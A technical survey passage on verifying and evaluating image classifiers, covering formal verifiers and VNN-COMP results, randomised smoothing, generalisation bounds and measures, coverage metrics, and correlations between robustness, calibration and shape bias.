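Suppose the correct class leads the other class by y = a − 0.5z + 0.05, where z also reaches the output by a path that skips the ReLU. The property holds if y is always positive. Combining the worst value of each term gives y ≥ 0 − 0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, which is too low to prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines a = 0 with z = 0.4, although a must be 0.4 when z is 0.4.

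The verifier can branch, which means splitting the problem into cases:

- If z ≥ 0, then a = z, so y = 0.5z + 0.05, which is at least 0.05.
- If z ≤ 0, then a = 0, so y = −0.5z + 0.05, which is also at least 0.05.

y is positive in both cases, which proves the property. Better verifiers can often avoid the split by bounding a with a sloping line instead of a fixed number. Here a is never less than 0.5z, so y is never less than 0.05. In a large network, though, no set of lines is tight everywhere. Each ReLU whose input could still be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion cases.

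A verifier can end with a proof, a counterexample (an allowed input that breaks the property) or no answer before time runs out.

### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, giving proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results.

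| Networks | Weights | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has more than 1,000 times as many weights as the transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG16 tasks and left more than a third of the transformer tasks undecided, even at ε = 1/255. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The VGG16 tasks ranged from changing one pixel to changing all of them, but the benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the changes, so the result doesn't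 show that verifiers can handle large input changes on large networks. No tool proved any of the traffic sign properties.

These counts don't show how robust the networks are on ordinary images. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer tasks, the benchmark organisers had removed images that a basic method could already verify.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both classified correctly and proved robust, is more informative. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to be easy to verify, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds for each property.

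| Data and size of change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because some undecided images may be robust. At 2/255, the standard network's robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide one's between 60.3% and 74.6%. These ranges overlap, so the proofs don't show which network is more robust. At 8/255, 35.5% is far below the 75.28% that the best network on RobustBench achieves under attack. Networks that are easy to verify are currently much less accurate.

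Verifiers can also be wrong, and their errors can be hard to detect. On a small transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark excluded most images with known counterexamples, so false proofs could go unnoticed. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten penalised answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

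Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in a car rounds every result. This might reverse a lead of one ten-millionth, though not normally a lead of 0.05.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large to verify layer by layer. It builds a new classifier from the original network:

1. The system makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
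2. The network classifies each noisy copy.
3. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the network chose most often.

A small change to the image moves the centre of the noise slightly, so the noisy copies before and after the change overlap heavily. This limits how far the share of votes for the winning class can fall. If the network gives that class with probability p, which must be above 50%, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change for any perturbation shorter than

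R = σ × probit(p)

The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, which is 2 on the probit scale, R is 0.5. A perturbation shorter than R could change a single colour value by almost half its range. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, it could change each by only a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

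The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, so the system has to use the smoothed version on the road. At 1,000 noisy copies per frame and 30 frames a second, this takes 30,000 runs of the network every second. The certificate is also statistical, because developers estimate p from a sample. If all 100,000 noisy copies in a sample get the same class, developers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. Like any robustness proof, the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so the answer may still be wrong.

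### The specification problem

A proof covers only the stated property and inputs. Developers could prove that a network is robust to changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel of 10,000 test photographs, but the next frame from a moving car would almost certainly differ from every one of those photographs by more than that. A pixel at the edge of a white road marking can go from dark to bright between frames, a change of far more than 8 steps out of 255.

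Engineers ultimately want the network to detect every pedestrian. To prove that it does, they would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, which nobody knows how to do. That is why developers train a network. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), people commonly see a neural network as a program that emerges from data.

Robustness to small changes is a substitute for such a definition, and sometimes the wrong one. Suppose a person in dark clothes at night differs from the background by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps in every pixel. The images with and without the person are then within 8/255 of each other. A network that is provably stable at 8/255 around either image must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

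Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks divide images into classes as people do. They generated 1,008 images, each designed so that two of four robust networks would confidently assign it different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because only one network in each pair could match a person's choice, but the narrow range shows that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. A second test used seventeen other robust networks that played no part in making the images, so their average was not fixed near 50%. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

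### Properties that engineers can state

One option is to verify networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft and advise the pilot whether to turn. Engineers can state directly which advice would be wrong when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last, the verification competition included rules about whether the prediction should rise or fall when the measurements change. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 62 tasks for that network, proving that the rule held in 45 and finding counterexamples in 17.

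In one benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. An image generator placed in front of the network turns the aircraft's position and heading into a picture of the taxiway, so a verifier can prove a property for a whole range of positions instead of around individual pictures. Several tools settled all 60 tasks, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so engineers also have to show that these represent what the real camera will record.

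Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers camera movements. The best tools solved 99 of 100 tasks, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera recording 30 frames a second on a car at 50 km/h moves about 46 centimetres between frames, over 40,000 times as far.

Engineers can also verify the whole control loop. In the cersyve benchmark, the network to be verified combines a controller, a model of how the system moves and a "safety certificate", a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every state marked safe meets the safety limits and that the system never moves from a state marked safe to one that isn't. The proof must cover every state within fixed bounds, not just those near test examples. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 cases and found counterexamples for the other six.

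Such a property is much closer to "the car does not hit anything" than pixel robustness is. But these systems have only two to six state variables, and the proof depends on an accurate model of how the system moves. If the loop includes a camera, engineers also need a model of the images it will produce.

### Supervisors under altered inputs

A supervisor computes its anomaly score from the input, just as the network computes a class, so changes to the input can cause errors in both. Even natural changes can do this. Henriksson and colleagues' street-scene supervisor, for example, became much less reliable on BDD100K.

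A supervisor that measures distances between features may reject an image only because it was compressed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, studied six large image models from OpenAI and Meta, whose features other systems often reuse. They altered images in nine ways, including fog, blur and JPEG compression, and measured the radius of the smallest ball that contained the features of all the altered copies of an image. The features often moved substantially. Average accuracy fell roughly in proportion to this movement, so the movement is also a useful warning.

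Deliberate changes are a harder test. Lust and Condurache found in 2020 that researchers usually evaluated methods for detecting uncertain, OOD and adversarial inputs separately. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa et al., 2025) proposes a single score for all three, which compares activity in several layers with what is typical for the predicted class. The paper also describes an older approach that filters the image and checks whether the network's answer changes. This works well only if the filters suit the attack. Attackers can also design changes that avoid detection, so a supervisor that catches changes meant to fool only the network may still miss changes meant to fool both the network and the supervisor.

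In principle, a verifier could prove that a supervisor still rejects a given outlier after any small change to it, since it can bound an anomaly score in the same way as a class score. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe includes this property. Altered pixels can't mislead checks that don't use the camera, such as a location check based on satellite positioning.

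## Can a network's internals show how well it will generalise?

A verifier uses a network's weights to prove how the network responds to a particular set of inputs. Researchers have also looked inside networks for broader signs of how well they will generalise. Some try to predict the gap between training and test performance from the weights. Others measure how much of the network a set of tests has exercised, or try to identify the features the network relies on.

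### Networks can fit random labels

Learning theory traditionally explains good generalisation by simplicity. If a model that can fit only a few patterns fits its training data, the fit is unlikely to be an accident, so the model will probably also do well on new data from the same source. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) showed that deep networks are not simple in this sense. Standard networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set even after every label was replaced with a random one.

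| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorised them. With ten classes, a test accuracy of about 10% is no better than guessing. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

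Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels to n examples with d input values each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values each, 103,072 weights are enough. The small Inception network has 16 times as many.

A measure that depends only on a network's design, such as its number of weights, can't explain why the network generalises, because it has the same value for the Inception network that gets 86% of new images right and for the one that gets 10% right. The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain the difference either. With random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, Inception's test accuracy on true labels was 89.1%, only about three points higher than without them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that generalises well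 even though it does not have a simple class of models. Many researchers have therefore looked for measures that depend on the trained network itself.

### Margins and sharpness

The margin of a training example is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

margin(x) = v_y(x) − max_{j≠y} v_j(x)

Here v_j is the raw score of class j, and y is the correct class. If the correct class scores 5 and the others score 3 and 0, the margin is 2. A large margin suggests that a small change would not alter the answer. But doubling every raw score doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so most bounds divide the margin by a norm, which measures the size of the weights. One example is the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each route through the network, adds the products and takes the square root.

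Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. According to *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), a common measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian matrix, which gives the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most. If the loss is flat around the final weights, the network does not depend on their exact values, which many researchers take as a sign that it has not merely memorised the data.

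The same paper describes Dinh and colleagues' 2017 objection that two networks can compute the same function but differ in sharpness. One example is a network with one ReLU and two weights, whose output is w₂ × max(0, w₁x). Setting both weights to 1 gives the same output for every x as setting w₁ to 10 and w₂ to 0.1. But adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output by 10% in the first network and by 100% in the second, so the second looks much sharper even though it generalises identically.

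### A PAC-Bayes bound

A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on a network's error on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds combine sharpness with the size of the weights. A standard version says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / (2n) ]

- P, the prior, is a probability distribution over weights that developers choose before seeing the training data.
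- Q, the posterior, is a distribution that may depend on the data. It is usually the trained weights with random noise added.
- L(Q) is the average error of networks drawn from Q on new inputs, and L̂(Q) is their average error on the n training examples.
- KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P.

If P and Q are both bell curves with standard deviation σ in every weight, centred on w₀ and on the trained weights w, then

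KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

Suppose a network has 50,000 training examples, its weights lie at a distance of 10 from w₀, and δ is 5%. If its training error is still 3% when noise of σ = 0.1 is added to the weights, the KL term is 5,000 and the bound is 3% + 22.4% = 25.4%. A sharper network might stay at 3% only with noise up to σ = 0.02. Its KL term would then be 125,000 and its bound 115%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

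Researchers call such a bound vacuous. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) notes that bounds for deep networks have historically been vacuous, and gives a guaranteed error of less than 200% as an example. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out one advantage of combining sharpness with the norm of the weights. Rescaling the weights to reduce sharpness often increases their norm, so it changes the combination less than it changes sharpness alone. However, the bound applies to the network with noise added to its weights, not to the exact network a developer would install in a car.

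### How well the measures predict the gap

Even a vacuous bound might correctly rank networks by how well they generalise. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures did this. They varied seven training and design settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three values for each, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped training at the same low loss so that training loss could not be used to tell which networks generalised better. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

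Each measure was scored with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of networks. τ is 1 if the measure is always higher for the network with the larger generalisation gap and −1 if it is always lower. Random guessing gives a τ of about 0.

| Measure | τ |
|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, with changes scaled to each weight | 0.484 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.400 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.293 |
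| Training loss | 0.149 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 |
| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 |

The best measure ranked about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. The spectral bound, which uses the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input, ranked about 77% of them incorrectly. It rose with depth, although the deeper networks in this experiment had smaller generalisation gaps.

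A measure can also score well simply because it tracks one setting, such as depth. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based only on a network's depth, with ties broken at random, would reach a τ of 0.362, almost as high as the path norm. They therefore also averaged τ over comparisons in which only one setting changed. On this average, the depth-only measure scored 0.11 and the best sharpness measure scored 0.516.

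For comparison, Jiang and colleagues simulated an observer who estimates each network's generalisation gap with some random error. The observer's τ was 0.714 when the typical error was two percentage points and 0.438 when it was five. The best measure was therefore only slightly more informative than knowing the gap to within about five points. A test set of 10,000 images usually gives a network's error to within half a point. Jiang and colleagues did not let the measures use held-out data because they wanted to explain generalisation, but a developer who only wants to know the error rate would do better to use a test set.

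Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a measure meant to explain generalisation should be judged by its worst result rather than its average, because averaging can hide consistent failures. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three, and trained ten networks, with different random seeds, for each setting. They ignored pairs whose difference in generalisation was small enough to be noise.

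Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one pair of settings. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some norm-based bounds rose when the researchers added data, even though the networks improved. The effect of changing depth was hard to predict with any of the measures, and many failed in most of those comparisons. The effect of width was hard to study because it was so small that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the researchers removed the noise.

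A measure that fails in some settings can still be useful within known limits, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat the failures as a way to find those limits. But a developer would have to know that a new network falls within those limits, and a safety argument could not rely only on the measure performing well on average.

### What no such measure can do

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for overparameterised networks, no measure computed only from the training data and the trained network can be close to the true error for every training algorithm and every source of data.

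A measure computed only from a network and its training data can't be accurate in every case. Suppose there are 100 possible images, all equally common, and a network correctly labels the 50 in its training set. If it also labels the other 50 correctly, its true error is 0. If coin flips decided the correct labels of those 50 instead, it gets about half of them wrong and its true error is about 25%. The network and the training data are the same in both cases, so the measure gives the same value, which must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

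The general theorem gives the same figure. It applies when the number of training examples is no more than half the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that networks of a given design can label in every possible way. The failures affect roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and data that the theorem considers, so they are not limited to a few strange cases.

A measure could also take the training algorithm into account. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain kinds of task well, no measure can estimate its error accurately on all tasks. For one family of algorithms on an artificial task with 11 classes, any estimate is wrong by about 45 percentage points at least 40% of the time.

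These theorems do not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. Real images are not labelled at random, and a bound can be tight if it relies on an assumption about the data that excludes such cases. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating these assumptions, and acknowledge that other researchers may doubt whether the theorems apply to existing bounds. A held-out test set avoids the problem because its labels provide information that the training data lack.

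### Bounds and measures in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made some bounds much tighter, but many of the older measures now look less reliable. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) call many of them fragile, because small changes in training that barely affect a network's test error can change the measure greatly. They trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and recorded one such measure, the path norm. With SGD as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the norm started at about 100,000 for small training sets, while with Adam it was near 0.1. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, it rose to between 100,000 and 1,000,000.

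The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image, slowly falling with SGD and rising with Adam. A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but had nearly the same value for handwritten digits and clothing as for CIFAR-10, which is much harder to learn.

Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond to the optimiser when the optimiser changes the network's predictions. They object to measures that change a lot while the predictions stay essentially the same. They prefer a bound based on the functions that a network design tends to produce with random weights. This bound correctly ranked the three datasets by difficulty, but it does not depend on how the network was trained, so it can't help a developer choose between two training recipes.

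Researchers still disagree about sharpness. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines a version that stays the same when a network's weights are rewritten without changing its function, which answers Dinh's objection in theory. The paper reports that this version tracked generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 where ordinary sharpness did not, although the estimate used in practice is not exactly invariant. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that flatter solutions are not always better, because the appropriate sharpness depends on how complex a function the task requires.

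Progress on the bounds is clearer. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the input space into regions and use the number of training examples in each to limit how far the true error can exceed the training error. Their bound was non-vacuous for all 30 ImageNet networks they tested, which had up to 600 million weights, without adding noise to the networks or compressing them. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives a bound that does not grow with the number of weights.

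Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, avoid measuring the weights altogether. They split the training data into five parts and train an extra network without one of them. The bound on the full network's error is the sum of three rates, each with an allowance for chance:

1. How often a nearest-neighbour rule gets the left-out examples wrong. The rule gives each example the most common label among the training examples whose features, in the extra network's last hidden layer, are closest to its own.
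2. How often the extra network disagrees with that rule.
3. How often the full network disagrees with the extra one on new, unlabelled images.

The full network can be wrong only if at least one of these events happens, so its error rate can't exceed the sum of their rates. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, this bound was 12.4%. When the features come from a network trained on other data and the nearest-neighbour rule is itself the classifier, the bound includes only the first rate and is much tighter.

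| Bound | Data and classifier | Guaranteed error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* | Handwritten digits, deep convolutional networks | 8.8–9.4% | 0.8–1.0% |
| Than and Phan | ImageNet, large vision transformer | 30% | 20% |
| Göring and colleagues | ImageNet, nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features | 23.1% | 20.9% |
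| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The tightest of these bounds rely on labelled examples that the classifier has not used, so they resemble an ordinary test. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, Göring and colleagues' smallest gap between bound and test error was 8.0 percentage points. By testing on 10,000 labelled images instead, a developer could establish with 95% confidence that the true error rate is less than one percentage point above the measured one. The bound's advantage is that it shows where the error comes from. The largest part of the bound was the nearest-neighbour error, so the main limit was how well the features separated the classes.

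### Why a perfect bound would not be enough

All these bounds define the true error as the error on inputs from the same source as the training data. Than and Phan, for example, assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Even a perfect bound would therefore give only the expected test error. For the pedestrian classifier with error rates of 1% on clear images and 20% in fog, a perfect bound computed from clear images alone would be 1%.

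Göring and colleagues' certificate also works on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in a similar way to ImageNet. They report this as evidence that it extends to distribution shift, but they built the nearest-neighbour rule from labelled ImageNet-V2 images and tested it on others from the same set. The guarantee therefore covers images from the same source as the labelled ones, and no one could have calculated it from ImageNet alone. The guaranteed error was 5.5 points above the measured error, compared with 2.2 points on ImageNet. Most of the increase comes from having about 2,000 evaluation images instead of 10,000, although they attribute it to the harder setting. With 10,000 images, their formula would give a gap of about 2.6 points.

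Theory does offer bounds for shifted data, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, covers them alongside impossibility results. The simplest adds the distance between the two sources:

error on new source ≤ error on old source + total variation distance

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two sources give to any event. If a tenth of the images in use are foggy and none were before, the distance is 10%, so the bound on the pedestrian classifier's error rate is 11%. Its actual error rate would be 2.9%, so the bound is valid but loose. Using the bound also requires knowing how common fog will be, and for a shift that nobody has foreseen, the distance is unknown.

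### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

Software engineers often measure how much of a program their tests have run. Henriksson and colleagues mention statement and branch coverage, which ISO 26262 defines, as the models for neuron coverage. A line of code that no test has run could contain a fault that no test could have found. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to a network:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input / all neurons

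For example, a network could have two inputs and four ReLU neurons, which compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 1 − x₁ − x₂ and set negative results to 0. The threshold is 0.

| Test input (x₁, x₂) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 50% |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 75% |
| (0.1, 0.8) | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 100% |

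Three inputs are enough for full coverage. With a threshold of 0.25, the same inputs would cover only neurons 1 and 2, or 50%, so the result depends heavily on the threshold the tester chooses.

Coverage describes the test inputs, not how well the network handles them. Suppose this network outputs "pedestrian" when neuron 1's value is larger than neuron 2's. Reversing that rule would change every answer but leave coverage at 100%. The comparison with software is also weak because a network's mistakes usually come from combinations of neurons. A hundred neurons that can each be on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations, and a test can switch on every neuron at least once while trying only a few of those combinations.

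Henriksson and colleagues argue that neuron coverage is inadequate for evaluating robustness. Testers can raise it with artificial inputs, but these may not resemble the unfamiliar inputs that a network will receive in use. They add that the reported improvements from such methods were only 2–3%. They are more positive about DeepGauge, a set of finer coverage criteria, and think its first results show it might help testers judge whether a test is adequate. Finer criteria can distinguish more kinds of internal activity, but they still don't measure whether the network's outputs are correct.

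Surprise adequacy measures how different a test input is from the training data, judged by the network's internal values. One version divides two distances:

surprise = distance from the input to the nearest training example of the predicted class / distance from that example to the nearest training example of any other class

If the first distance is 2 and the second is 4, the surprise is 0.5. An input at a distance of 6 from the same example would score 1.5. Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into equal bins and counts how many contain at least one test input. With four bins between 0 and 2, tests that score 0.2, 0.4 and 1.6 fall into two of them, so coverage is 50%. A good set of tests should include both ordinary and surprising inputs.

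This score is closely related to those of supervisors that measure distances between features and has the same weakness. In Li and colleagues' classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a dog would get a low surprise score because its features resemble a cat's. Surprise adequacy can help testers choose which images to label next, but high surprise coverage does not show that the network will handle inputs they left out.

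### Internal features and attribution maps

Interpretability research tries to find out what a network has learned, which could reveal a shortcut before it causes a failure. Göring and colleagues provide experimental evidence that internal features matter for generalisation. In ordinary networks, images of the same class tend to have similar features. When the researchers destroyed this pattern, the network still classified 100% of its training images correctly but no longer generalised. An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the experiment tested generalisation only to new images from the same source as the training images.

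The most direct evidence for altered images is Liu and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as fog, blur or compression moves a model's features. A developer can measure this movement without labels, but has to know which alterations to try. The finding also doesn't establish that measuring it identifies the better of two networks with equal test accuracy.

An attribution map shows how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Vallon and colleagues describe a method by Hinns and colleagues that compares attributions across several models from the same training pipeline to detect underspecification. Underspecification can lead equally accurate models to rely on different features.

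Agreement between the maps would be less informative, because networks can all rely on the same cue and still generalise badly. The networks that Teney and colleagues trained in the standard way on collages all relied on the handwritten digit, so their maps would presumably have matched, but that cue failed in three of the four tests.

A person who knew that the digit was the wrong cue could spot that problem by looking at a map. The same is true of the skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks. But a map may highlight the right place without showing which feature there the network uses. For example, a map that highlights a pedestrian's legs doesn't show whether the network responds to their shape or to the texture of the trousers, and only the shape would help it recognise someone in a long coat.

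The 50 ImageNet networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained would be a good test for any of these methods, because the networks' test accuracy barely predicted which would do best on pixelated images. To be more useful than test accuracy, an internal measure would have to predict which networks do best on pixelated images without using any.

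## Do the measures agree with one another?

If networks that did well on one measure also did well on the others, a developer could run a few tests and skip the rest. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) looked for such links in 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, comparing nine qualities: accuracy, three kinds of robustness, calibration error, class balance, object focus, shape bias and the number of weights.

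### How they measured the qualities

Each kind of robustness is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on ordinary images

A network that correctly classifies 80% of ordinary images and 40% of corrupted ones has a corruption robustness of 0.5. For attack robustness, the altered images come from two standard attacks. For robustness to new domains, they are sketches, silhouettes and other unusual pictures of familiar classes.

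Calibration error combines expected calibration error (ECE) with a similar measure that covers the probabilities of all 1,000 classes. Most of those probabilities are close to 0, so the combined figure is very small. One ResNet had an ECE of 0.05 but a combined error of 0.0023.

Object focus tests whether a network relies on the background, as when it recognises a cow by the grass. The testers paste objects onto other backgrounds and compare two accuracies:

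object focus = 1 − (accuracy with backgrounds from the same class − accuracy with backgrounds from random classes)

If a network scores 85% with backgrounds from the same class and 78% with random ones, its object focus is 0.93.

Shape bias comes from artificial images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin:

shape bias = answers that match the shape / answers that match the shape or the texture

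A network that answers "cat" 24 times, "elephant" 56 times and something else 20 times has a shape bias of 0.30, close to the average in the study. The figure for people is 0.96, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024). Hesse and colleagues count a higher shape bias as better but acknowledge that some tasks depend on texture.

Class balance measures how evenly a network treats the classes. SD stands for the standard deviation across classes, and a class's confidence is the average softmax value that its images receive for the correct class:

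class balance = √[(1 − SD of class accuracies) × (1 − SD of class confidences)]

If the standard deviations of accuracy and confidence across classes are both 0.20, class balance is 0.80. If the network is instead equally unsure about every class, the standard deviation of its confidence is 0 and its class balance rises to 0.89, even though its accuracy is no more even.

### Correlations across the 326 networks

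The table gives rank correlations, with an asterisk marking those too weak to distinguish from zero. A positive correlation with calibration error means that networks with more of the other quality tend to be worse calibrated.

| | Accuracy | Attack robustness | Corruption robustness | New domains | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack robustness | 0.44 | – | 0.01* | −0.08* | 0.07* |
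| Corruption robustness | 0.62 | 0.01* | – | 0.80 | 0.08* |
| New domains | 0.35 | −0.08* | 0.80 | – | 0.25 |
| Calibration error | −0.12 | 0.07* | 0.08* | 0.25 | – |
| Class balance | 0.53 | 0.08* | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Object focus | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.09* |
| Shape bias | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Most qualities improve with accuracy. Calibration error is the exception. Its correlation with accuracy is only −0.12, and it has no clear link to attack robustness, corruption robustness or object focus.

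Calibration error correlates most strongly with class balance, at 0.49, so networks with better class balance tend to be worse calibrated. Low confidence may explain part of this, because a very underconfident network is badly calibrated but gets a high class balance. Vision-language models, which classify an image by matching it to written class names, fit this pattern. Their average calibration error was 0.0337, compared with 0.0044 for similar ordinary networks, and their class balance was 0.90 instead of 0.79. Hesse and colleagues suggest instead that their class balance is high because they learn their features without class labels.

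Hesse and colleagues found almost no overall correlation between attack robustness and robustness to corruption or new domains, but the correlations were negative among convolutional networks and positive among transformers. When they used only networks like those in an earlier study, the overall correlations rose to 0.65 and 0.69.

The choice of networks can reverse a correlation. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. The more accurate of these had a lower shape bias, whereas accuracy and shape bias were positively correlated (0.26) across the 326 networks, which have many designs. Attack robustness was again unrelated to most other results.

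### Two training methods compared

Hesse and colleagues also compared networks of the same or similar designs trained in different ways. The table shows averages for two of these comparisons, one with adversarial training and one with A1, a modern 600-epoch recipe that combines strong augmentation with other techniques.

| | Ordinary (11 networks) | Adversarial training (11) | Ordinary (19) | A1 (19) |
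|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Attack robustness | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| New domains | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | 0.0044 | 0.0030 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Across all 326 networks, accuracy and attack robustness tend to rise together. But adversarial training raised attack robustness while also raising the error rate on ordinary images from 18% to 26%, a large increase to accept if nobody attacks the system. The correlation therefore does not predict what happens when a developer changes the training.

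The average can also hide which classes benefit. *GF-Score* (2026) reports that networks with higher overall robustness tended to have larger differences in robustness between classes.

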